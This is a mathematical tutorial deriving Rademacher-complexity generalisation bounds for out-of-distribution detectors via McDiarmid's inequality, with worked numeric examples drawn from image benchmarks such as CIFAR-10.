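# Rademacher-complexity generalisation bounds for out-of-distribution detectors, and the role of McDiarmid's inequality

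## Out-of-distribution detection as a problem of estimating error from samples

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). A detector typically works alongside a classifier and rejects inputs that look OOD, so that a person or a more cautious procedure can handle them. Developers build detectors from finite samples, and a detector's error on those samples may be well below its error on future inputs. Learning theory bounds this difference. The standard bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random noise, and McDiarmid's inequality, a theorem about quantities that depend only slightly on each data point.

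CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. A classifier trained on its 50,000 training images can only answer with one of these classes, so it assigns one even to a photograph of a house number, possibly with high confidence. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, includes this case, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as one of the OOD sets. The paper divides the classifier's job into two tasks: deciding whether an image belongs to any known class and, if it does, identifying which one. OOD detection is only the first task.

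In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's uncertainty about the label is a different quantity from the unfamiliarity of the input. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane "dog" if the airplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. A good classifier can also be unsure of the label when the image is plainly ID, because many photographs in ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, show several objects. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with OOD images, uncertainty scores ranked a random OOD image above a random ID one only about 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

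### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A scoring function $s$ gives each input a number. Here a higher number means "more likely OOD", though some papers use the opposite convention. A detector is a scoring function with a threshold $t$. It rejects $x$ if $s(x) > t$ and accepts it otherwise. One simple score is the negative of the classifier's largest class probability. If that probability is 0.98 for one image and 0.31 for another, their scores are −0.98 and −0.31, and a threshold of −0.5 rejects only the second.

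The detector can err by rejecting an ID input or accepting an OOD one. Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but lets more OOD inputs through. Researchers often compare detectors at one point on this trade-off by reporting FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores based on a classifier's output, across 14 models trained on ImageNet.

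The name FPR95 is used for two different measurements. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition just given. *MorphSNN* (2026), a paper on spiking neural networks, uses the reverse: the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two values can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs then accepts about 43% of OOD inputs, while a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs rejects about 90% of ID inputs.

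If the ID and OOD distributions were known, no learning would be needed. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the density of OOD inputs at $x$ divided by the density of ID inputs there. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more OOD inputs at any given rate of false rejections. The ratio does not involve the class labels, which also shows that detection and classification are separate tasks. In practice nobody knows either density, so the detector has to be learned from a sample of each distribution. This makes OOD detection a binary classification problem with labels "ID" and "OOD".

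### Where the OOD sample comes from

The ID sample is easy to get, since the classifier's training set will do. The OOD sample is the awkward one, because nobody knows in advance what will turn up in deployment. The usual solution is a stand-in. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed collecting a large and varied set of OOD examples, the auxiliary outliers, and training on them together with the ID data. For CIFAR-10 they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. They then fine-tuned a trained classifier to minimise

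$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big].$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the ID distribution, $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of the auxiliary outliers, and $f_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives class $y$. The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy $H$ between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's output, which is smallest when the classifier gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the top probability down on outliers while keeping it high on ID images, so the simple score from above separates the two groups better. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

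This worked well. Hendrycks and colleagues use the reversed FPR95, which fell from 34.9% to 9.5% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and from 62.7% to 38.5% with CIFAR-100. The test outliers came from different datasets than the auxiliary ones, so part of what the network learned carried over. This is an experimental finding, whereas the basic theory covers only new outliers from the same $P_{\text{out}}$, and outliers of another kind need a further argument.

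Outlier exposure never explicitly asks the network whether an image is ID or OOD, so one may wonder whether binary classification is the right model for it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a plain ID-versus-OOD discriminator that shared its network with a classifier, and it detected OOD inputs about as well as outlier exposure. They also worked out the score that outlier exposure would reach with unlimited data and perfect training. With $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ for the probability that $x$ is ID and $K$ for the number of classes, the top class probability becomes

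$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\Big[\max_y p(y\mid x,\text{in}) - \tfrac1K\Big] + \tfrac1K .$$

The bracket is zero for an ID image whose label is equally likely to be any of the $K$ classes. Such an image is indistinguishable from an outlier, even if it certainly came from $P_{\text{in}}$. Outlier exposure therefore mixes some of the classifier's label uncertainty into binary detection. The binary model is a good approximation of outlier exposure and is exact for the plain discriminator.

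### Expected and empirical risk

Let the ID sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$ consist of independent draws from $P_{\text{in}}$, and the OOD sample $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ of independent draws from $P_{\text{out}}$. A loss $\ell$ gives each decision a cost between 0 and 1. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a detector $f$, write $\ell_{\text{in}}(f,x)$ for its cost on an ID input and $\ell_{\text{out}}(f,x)$ for its cost on an OOD input. The expected risks are the average losses over the whole distributions,

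$$R_{\text{in}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}[\ell_{\text{in}}(f,x)],\qquad R_{\text{out}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}[\ell_{\text{out}}(f,x)],$$

and the empirical risks are the averages over the samples at hand,

$$\hat R_{\text{in}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_{\text{in}}(f,x_i),\qquad \hat R_{\text{out}}(f)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \ell_{\text{out}}(f,x'_j).$$

With the 0/1 loss, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. FPR95 is then $R_{\text{out}}$ at the threshold where $R_{\text{in}}$ equals 0.05. Training usually minimises a weighted sum, $\hat R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha \hat R_{\text{out}}(f)$, where a larger $\alpha$ penalises missed outliers more. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Wang, Fang and colleagues write outlier exposure in this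 form, with the classification loss as the ID part.

The generalisation gap is the expected risk minus the empirical risk, $R(f)-\hat R(f)$. Each of the two samples has its own gap, but the same reasoning applies to both, so it is enough to consider one sample of size $n$ and drop the subscripts.

The bounds require a bounded loss, but the cross-entropy used to train networks is unbounded. For example, assigning the right answer a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8. A theorem for losses between 0 and 1 therefore applies to the trained network's 0/1 error or to a clipped loss. The bounds hold even when the ID and OOD distributions overlap, whereas Zhang and colleagues define OOD strictly, requiring nearly all of the OOD probability to lie where the ID distribution has practically none. With overlap, no detector can reduce both risks to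 zero, but the gap between a detector's risk on the sample and its risk on the distribution can still be small.

### A detector fixed in advance

Take a single detector, chosen before anyone looks at the sample. Its empirical risk is an average of $n$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about such averages, gives

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta .$$

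For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.012. So if a detector accepts 30% of 10,000 sampled outliers, we can say with 95% confidence that it accepts at most about 31.2% of all outliers.

The phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$" is easy to misread. The probability is over the draw of the sample. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own 10,000 outliers and tested the same detector, the inequality would fail in about 50 of them at most, and a laboratory has no way of telling from its sample whether it is one of the 50. The phrase does not mean that the detector will be right about the next input with probability 95%. The chance of an error on the next outlier is $R(f)$, which might be 0.3 whatever value $\delta$ has. Lowering $\delta$ makes a failure of the inequality rarer and the square root larger, and leaves the detector exactly as it was. (To have the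 inequality for the ID sample and for the OOD sample at once, one can use $\delta/2$ in each.)

### Choosing the detector after seeing the data

Training searches through many detectors and keeps one that did well on the sample, so the argument, which assumes a detector fixed in advance, no longer applies.

Hoeffding's inequality can give a false bound on a detector's risk when the same sample is used to choose the detector and measure its error. Suppose 1,000 detectors each accept or reject every possible outlier according to their own independent coin tosses, fixed in advance, so that each has a risk of 0.5. If all of them are tested on the same 100 outliers, a typical detector makes about 50 errors, but the best usually makes around 34. For $n=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root in Hoeffding's inequality is 0.122, so the formula would put the best detector's risk at no more than about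 0.46, although it is actually 0.5. The bound holds for nearly every detector considered individually, but it fails for the selected one in almost every repetition of the experiment.

Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, explain the failure in terms of bad samples. For each fixed function, its inequality fails on a set of samples with total probability at most $\delta$. This set differs between functions, so whatever sample is drawn, the inequality may well fail for some function, and a search for low empirical risk tends to find such functions.

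If the function class is rich enough, the gap can be as large as possible. For example, a detector can store the training outliers, reject those images and accept everything else. Its empirical risk is zero on both samples, provided they have no image in common. If exact repeats never occur, it accepts every new outlier, so $R_{\text{out}}=1$. Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, use the same construction to show that the gap is 1 at every sample size, so more data does not help here.

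The remedy is to restrict the search and to ask for a stronger guarantee. Let the function class $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all scoring functions that training could return, together with their thresholds if training picks those too. Uniform convergence means that the gap is small for every member of $\mathcal{F}$ at once, in other words that

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)$$

is small with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The supremum, sup, is the largest value, or the limit of the largest values.) There is now a single set of unlucky samples for the whole class. Outside it the inequality holds for whichever detector training returns, no matter how training found it. It also covers a threshold set from the data, as happens with FPR95, provided that $\mathcal{F}$ contains every threshold.

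For a class of $N$ functions, one can add up each function's probability of an unlucky sample. The lecture slides *Uniform Convergence* show that replacing $\log(1/\delta)$ by $\log(N/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's inequality limits each probability to $\delta/N$, so the total is at most $\delta$. In the example with 1,000 coin-tossing detectors, the allowance grows from 0.122 to 0.223, and the winner's bound becomes about 0.56, so it holds again. The increase is modest for larger samples. At $n=10{,}000$, choosing among 1,000 detectors raises the allowance from 0.012 to 0.022, and choosing among a million raises it to 0.029.

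Testing the finished detector on a sample that played no part in training avoids this problem. The detector doesn't depend on that sample, so the simple inequality for a fixed detector applies. Uniform convergence is useful for getting a guarantee from the training sample itself, or for working out in advance how much data a kind of detector needs.

### Rademacher complexity

Counting functions does not work for real detectors. Even the class of rules "reject if $x$ exceeds $t$", for a single number $x$, contains one rule for each $t$, so $\log N$ is infinite. But most of these rules are indistinguishable on a given sample, since moving $t$ between two neighbouring data points changes no decision. The bound should therefore depend on how much the class's decisions on the sample can vary, which Rademacher complexity measures.

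Attach to each data point $z_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of everything else. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal{F}$ on the sample is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i)\right],$$

and the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ is its average over samples. The sum is large when $f$ is high at the points with a plus sign and low at those with a minus sign. Since the signs are pure noise, a class that can always produce such a function could also fit the noise in real data. A class with one member has complexity zero, because its sum averages out to zero over the signs, as the lecture chapter *Rademacher complexity* notes. The sup is what makes the number positive: it picks a function after seeing the signs, much as training picks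 a detector after seeing the data.

Let $x_1<x_2$ be two data points, and let $f(x)=1$ mean "reject". A threshold rule rejects neither point, only $x_2$, or both, so the possible patterns $(f(x_1),f(x_2))$ are $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, but not $(1,0)$. The table gives the largest value of $\tfrac12(\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\sigma_2 f(x_2))$ over these patterns for each of the four pairs of signs.

| Signs $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ | Threshold rules only | With the pattern $(1,0)$ as well |
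|---|---|---|
| $(+1,+1)$ | 1, from $(1,1)$ | 1 |
| $(+1,-1)$ | 0, from $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ | 0.5, from $(1,0)$ |
| $(-1,+1)$ | 0.5, from $(0,1)$ | 0.5 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | 0, from $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The threshold rules lack the pattern needed to match one of the four sign combinations, so their Rademacher complexity is 0.375 instead of 0.5. No class with outputs 0 and 1 can exceed 0.5 at any sample size, because the best possible function outputs 1 at exactly the points with a plus sign, and on average half of the points have one.

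The same figures hold for the 0/1 losses of these rules, which are the functions used in a bound on risk. The loss equals $f(x)$ on an ID point and $1-f(x)$ on an OOD point. The OOD case adds a term that averages to zero and flips the random sign in front of $f(x)$, which doesn't change that sign's distribution.

Two points are too few to distinguish a simple class from a flexible one, but the difference becomes clear with more data. A class that can produce every pattern has complexity 0.5 at every sample size. For threshold rules, the complexity is the expected value of the largest sum of random signs to the right of a cut, divided by $n$. That expected sum grows only like $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, so the complexity is about 0.008 at $n=10{,}000$. The general bound, which follows from McDiarmid's inequality and an argument that introduces the random signs, limits the gap to twice the Rademacher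 complexity of the losses plus the same square root as for a single detector. For threshold rules on 10,000 points, this is roughly $0.016+0.012=0.028$. For the class with every pattern, the bound is vacuous because twice the complexity is already 1, the largest value the risk can take.

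## How McDiarmid's inequality, ghost samples and random signs give the bound

Fix a function class $\mathcal F$ and a loss with values between 0 and 1. Let the sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ consist of independent draws from one distribution, which may be the ID or the OOD one. Each detector $f$ has a loss $\ell(f,z)$ on every possible input $z$. The functions $z\mapsto \ell(f,z)$, one for each $f$ in $\mathcal F$, make up the loss class $\mathcal G$. By the general theorem, the following inequality holds for all detectors in the class at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

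$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_S(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give a compact proof. They write the middle term, which accounts for searching a whole class, as the complexity of $\mathcal F$. But their proof treats the functions' values as losses, so the term has to be the complexity of the loss class.

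The proof is about a single number, the largest gap in the class:

$$\Phi(S)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(R(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big).$$

Every detector that training could return has a gap of at most $\Phi(S)$. McDiarmid's inequality shows that $\Phi(S)$ rarely exceeds its mean by much. A separate argument, using a ghost sample and random signs, shows that the mean is at most $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$.

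### How far one point can move the largest gap

Replace one data point $z_i$ by any other point, and call the new sample $S^{(i)}$. The expected risk $R(f)$ does not depend on the sample. The empirical risk is an average of $n$ losses, only one of which has changed, and that one stays between 0 and 1. So the empirical risk changes by at most $1/n$, and for every $f$

$$R(f)-\hat R_{S^{(i)}}(f)\;\le\;R(f)-\hat R_S(f)+\frac1n\;\le\;\Phi(S)+\frac1n .$$

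The right-hand side does not depend on $f$, so it also bounds the supremum of the left-hand side over $f$, which gives $\Phi(S^{(i)})\le\Phi(S)+1/n$. Exchanging the two samples gives $\Phi(S)\le\Phi(S^{(i)})+1/n$, so replacing one point changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$.

For example, suppose that outlier scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that five sampled outliers score 0.3, 0.35, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold just below 0.3 accepts 30% of all outliers but none of these five, so the gap is 0.3, the largest at any threshold. If the outlier at 0.3 is replaced by one at 0.95, the largest gap occurs just below 0.6, where the detector accepts 60% of all outliers but only one of the five, a gap of 0.4. The largest gap has changed by 0.1, which is within the limit of 1/5, even though it now occurs at a different threshold.

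Hoeffding's inequality is not enough because of this switching. It applies to averages of independent terms, such as the gap of any one threshold. But $\Phi$ depends on which threshold is worst, and that depends on all five points together, so $\Phi$ does not split into one term per point.

### McDiarmid's inequality

McDiarmid's inequality asks only for bounded differences. A function $g$ of $n$ variables has bounded differences with constants $c_1,\dots,c_n$ if changing the $i$-th variable alone never changes $g$ by more than $c_i$, whatever values the other variables have. Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid’s Inequality*, states the theorem as follows: if $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are independent, then for every $\varepsilon>0$

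$$\Pr\big(g(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)-\mathbb E\,g(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\right).$$

For $\Phi$ every $c_i$ is $1/n$, so the sum of squares is $n\cdot 1/n^2=1/n$ and the right-hand side becomes $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Phi(S)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\Phi(S)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta .$$

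If the class has only one member, $\Phi$ is an average with mean zero, and McDiarmid's inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. With more members the mean is usually positive, and it has to be bounded separately because McDiarmid's inequality gives no information about its size. When the 1,000 coin-tossing detectors are tested on 100 outliers, the best makes around 34 errors although its risk is 0.5, so the largest gap averages about 0.16. Given that average, McDiarmid's inequality guarantees that the largest gap stays below $0.16+0.122$ in at least 95% of samples.

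In the usual proof, given in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation* (Devroye, 1991), the sample is revealed one point at a time. Let $V_k$ be the expected value of $g$ once the first $k$ points are known and the rest are still random. Then $V_0$ is the mean of $g$ and $V_n$ is $g$ itself. This sequence is a martingale, meaning the expected next value equals the current one. The deviation $g-\mathbb E g$ is the sum of the steps $D_k=V_k-V_{k-1}$.

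With the first $k-1$ points fixed, the step $D_k$ depends only on $Z_k$, has mean zero, and lies in an interval of length $c_k$. The interval has this length because changing $Z_k$ changes $g$ by at most $c_k$ for any fixed values of the later points. The later points are independent of $Z_k$, so their distribution stays the same, and the average of $g$ over them also changes by at most $c_k$.

Hoeffding's lemma applies to a step of this kind. If $X$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length $c$, then $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda X}\le e^{\lambda^2c^2/8}$ for every $\lambda>0$. Because the exponential function is convex, $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda X}$ is largest when $X$ takes only the two end values of the interval. In that case, $\log\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda X}$ as a function of $u=\lambda c$ starts at zero with slope zero, and its second derivative never exceeds $1/4$, so it is at most $u^2/8$.

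Applying the lemma to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first gives

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(g-\mathbb E g)}\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda^2}{8}\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2\Big).$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability that $g-\mathbb E g$ reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-\lambda\varepsilon}$ times this quantity. The product is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon/\sum c_i^2$, where its exponent is $-2\varepsilon^2/\sum c_i^2$. A proof that used only $|D_k|\le c_k$ would have to allow an interval of length $2c_k$ rather than $c_k$, which would divide the exponent by four and double the square root in the final bound.

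### The ghost sample and the random signs

The mean of $\Phi$ is hard to bound directly because it contains $R(f)$, which depends on the unknown distribution. The proof gets rid of $R(f)$ with a ghost sample $S'=(z_1',\dots,z_n')$, a second set of $n$ independent draws from the same distribution. Nobody collects this sample, since it has a role only inside the proof. Its average loss has mean $R(f)$, so

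$$\mathbb E\,\Phi(S)=\mathbb E_S\sup_{f}\mathbb E_{S'}\big[\hat R_{S'}(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{S,S'}\sup_{f}\big[\hat R_{S'}(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big].$$

The inequality holds because choosing $f$ after seeing the ghost sample never gives a smaller average difference than choosing it beforehand. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two detectors has a difference of $+0.1$ and which has $-0.1$. Each detector's difference averages zero, so choosing before the toss gives an average of zero, while choosing after it can give $0.1$ every time. In the lecture notes *Rademacher complexity*, Danica Sutherland interprets the right-hand side as the most that any function in the class overfits relative to a test set, which here is the same size as the training set.

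Written out, the difference inside the supremum is $\frac1n\sum_i\big[\ell(f,z_i')-\ell(f,z_i)\big]$. Now toss a coin for each $i$, and exchange $z_i$ and $z_i'$ if it comes up tails. Both points are independent draws from one distribution, so the two samples are exactly as likely after the exchange as before, and the mean of the supremum stays the same. An exchange reverses the sign of the $i$-th difference. The coin tosses therefore put a random sign $\sigma_i$ in front of each difference:

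$$\mathbb E_{S,S'}\sup_{f}\big[\hat R_{S'}(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big]=\mathbb E_{S,S',\sigma}\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big[\ell(f,z_i')-\ell(f,z_i)\big].$$

This step, called symmetrisation, works inside a supremum because one exchange reverses the sign of the difference for every $f$ at once. Knowing only that the difference is as likely to be positive as negative for each $f$ separately would not be enough.

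The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the expression is at most a part with the ghost points plus a part with the real points. The ghost part is $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$ by definition. The real part has signs $-\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i$, but these have the same distribution, so it is also $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$. Hence $\mathbb E\,\Phi(S)\le 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$, and together with McDiarmid's inequality this proves the theorem. The 2 in front of the complexity comes from having two samples, real and ghost, while the 2 under the square root comes from McDiarmid's exponent.

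Bandeira and colleagues motivate the random signs with a form of cross-validation. They split the sample at random into two halves and subtract the average loss on one half from the average loss on the other. The difference is $\frac2n\sum_i\sigma_i\,\ell(f,z_i)$, where the sign $\sigma_i$ indicates which half $z_i$ is in. So $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$ is roughly the expected value of the largest such difference over all detectors in the class.

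How tight the bound from ghost samples and random signs is depends on the class of detectors. For detectors that can store any set of outliers and accept everything else, the complexity is 0.5 and the largest gap is 1, so the factor of 2 is exactly right. For threshold rules on 10,000 points, the mean largest gap is about 0.006, while twice the complexity is about 0.016.

### From losses to scores

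The theorem contains the complexity of the losses, but the complexity of the scoring functions is usually easier to work out. The contraction lemma connects the two. A function $\phi$ of one real variable is $L$-Lipschitz if $|\phi(u)-\phi(v)|\le L|u-v|$ for all $u$ and $v$, in other words if it is nowhere steeper than $L$. If $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ are all $L$-Lipschitz, then on any sample

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\phi_i(f(x_i))\;\le\;L\;\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

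The functions $\phi_i$ may differ from point to point, so the loss can depend on the label of each point.

The proof removes the $\phi_i$ one at a time. Take $L=1$, since other values only rescale both sides, and average over the sign of the first point alone. This gives half the supremum, over pairs $f$ and $f'$, of

$$\phi_1(f(x_1))-\phi_1(f'(x_1))+A(f)+A(f'),$$

where $A$ collects the terms of all the other points. The Lipschitz condition limits the difference of the first two terms to $|f(x_1)-f'(x_1)|$. The rest of the expression does not change when $f$ and $f'$ trade places, so one can always name the pair so that $f(x_1)\ge f'(x_1)$ and drop the absolute value. What remains is the original expression with $f(x_1)$ in place of $\phi_1(f(x_1))$. Repeating this for the other points proves the lemma.

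The 0/1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 and so is not Lipschitz for any $L$. The usual way round this is a ramp. For a detector with score $s$ and threshold $t$, let the margin $u$ be $s(x)-t$ on an OOD input and $t-s(x)$ on an ID input, so that a positive margin means a correct decision. The ramp loss is 1 for $u\le0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $u=\gamma$, and is 0 from there on. It is never below the 0/1 loss, and it is $1/\gamma$-Lipschitz. Writing $\hat R_S^{\gamma}(f)$ for the average ramp loss on the sample and $\mathcal U$ for the class of functions $s-t$, the theorem and the lemma give, for the true error rate $R(f)$,

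$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_S^{\gamma}(f)+\frac2\gamma\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal U)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term, but it also penalises correct decisions whose scores lie close to the threshold. Choosing the threshold during training adds little to the complexity, at most $T/\sqrt n$ if the threshold lies between $-T$ and $T$. This follows because, as the notes *Rademacher complexity* show, the complexity of a class of sums is the sum of the complexities when each summand can vary freely.

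### Computing the complexity from the sample

The complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$ depends on the unknown distribution, so we apply McDiarmid's inequality a second time to replace it with the empirical complexity $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal G)$, which depends only on the sample.

For any fixed signs, replacing one data point changes $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,\ell(f,z_i)$ by at most $1/n$ for every $f$. The supremum, and its average over the signs, therefore also change by at most $1/n$. Splitting $\delta$ into two equal parts, McDiarmid's inequality gives

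$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)\le\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi(S)\le 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

each with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. The complexity enters the bound with a factor of 2, so its square root counts twice. Together with the one from $\Phi$ that makes three:

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_S(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

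For 10,000 points and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is now 0.041 instead of 0.012.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use McDiarmid's inequality again to prove that a single random draw of the signs gives a good estimate of the average over signs. The supremum is harder to compute because it amounts to finding the best possible fit to random labels, which they note is difficult for the classes of practical interest. Most published bounds therefore use a mathematically derived upper limit on the complexity.

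### One bound for both samples

A detector has an ID sample of size $n$ and an OOD sample of size $m$. One could apply the theorem to each with $\delta/2$ and add the results. It is slightly better to apply McDiarmid's inequality once, to the largest gap in the weighted risk $R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(f)$. Replacing an ID point moves this gap by at most $1/n$, and replacing an OOD point moves it by at most $\alpha/m$. McDiarmid's inequality allows unequal constants and does not require the points to share a distribution, so the sum of squares is $1/n+\alpha^2/m$. The ghost-sample argument still runs separately for each sample, pairing ID points with ID points and OOD points with OOD points. With $\mathcal G_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathcal G_{\text{out}}$ for the two loss classes, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

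$$R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(f)\le \hat R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha\hat R_{\text{out}}(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G_{\text{in}})+2\alpha\,\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal G_{\text{out}})+\sqrt{\Big(\frac1n+\frac{\alpha^2}{m}\Big)\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2}} .$$

With 50,000 ID images, 10,000 outliers, $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.013. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to each sample separately would give 0.020. Most of the 0.013 comes from the outlier sample, which is smaller, so collecting more ID images would hardly reduce it.

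### What the proof assumes

Both halves of the proof rely on independent draws. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 image crops, ten from each of 1,000 photographs. Replacing one photograph can change ten losses, so it can move the largest gap by 10/10,000, or 1/1,000. The bound still holds if one counts photographs instead of crops, but the square-root term is then 0.039, about three times the 0.012 obtained by counting crops. Consecutive video frames cause the same difficulty, and they often have no clear boundaries for dividing them into independent groups.

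The proof assumes a single distribution in the symmetrisation step, which swaps each real point with a ghost point. When the draws are independent but come from different distributions, the proof still works if each $z_i$ has a ghost point from its own distribution. The expected risk in the bound is then the average risk over those distributions. Outliers collected from ten websites in fixed proportions therefore give a guarantee for that mixture of websites, but not for an eleventh website.

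The limits on the loss must hold for every function in the class and every possible input. If losses lie between $a$ and $b$, changing one sample point moves the largest gap by at most $(b-a)/n$, and the square-root term is multiplied by $b-a$. The largest loss seen in training can be far below $b$, so it cannot be used in place of $b$. For example, suppose a loss is 10,000 on one input in 100,000 and zero on all others. Its expected value is 0.1, but about 90% of samples of size 10,000 contain only zeros. In those samples the average loss and the observed range are both zero, so a bound based on the observed range would wrongly put the risk at zero. Published proofs for OOD detectors do not always meet the requirement that the limits hold for every function and input.

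Some versions of McDiarmid's inequality require bounded differences only on a set of high probability. *An extension of Mcdiarmid's inequality* (Combes, 2015) proves one, showing that such functions concentrate around their mean conditional on that set, which may differ from the ordinary mean. In the example just given, the conditional mean over inputs with zero loss is 0, and the ordinary mean is 0.1. Anyone who uses the extension has to bound the gap between the two means separately.

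The function class has to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. If it depends on the data, replacing one point can change which functions are in it, and the largest gap may move by more than $1/n$. Symmetrisation also fails, because exchanging a real point with a ghost point would change the class too. This can easily happen in OOD detection. Outlier exposure, for instance, starts from a classifier trained on the ID images. If we take that classifier's features as given and count only the last layer as the function class, the class depends on the ID sample. The proof then fails for the ID part of the bound, but the OOD part is unaffected if the outliers had no role in training the features.

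If the size of a class is chosen from the data, as with all scores whose weights are no larger than those that training produced, one can use a list of classes $\mathcal F_1,\mathcal F_2,\dots$ fixed in advance. The $k$-th class gets the failure probability $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so the bounds for all the classes hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, and one may pick any class after seeing the data. At 10,000 points and $\delta=0.05$, choosing the tenth class raises the square root from 0.012 to 0.020. Bartlett and Mendelson use a device of this kind in their bound for decision trees.

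### Where the tools come from

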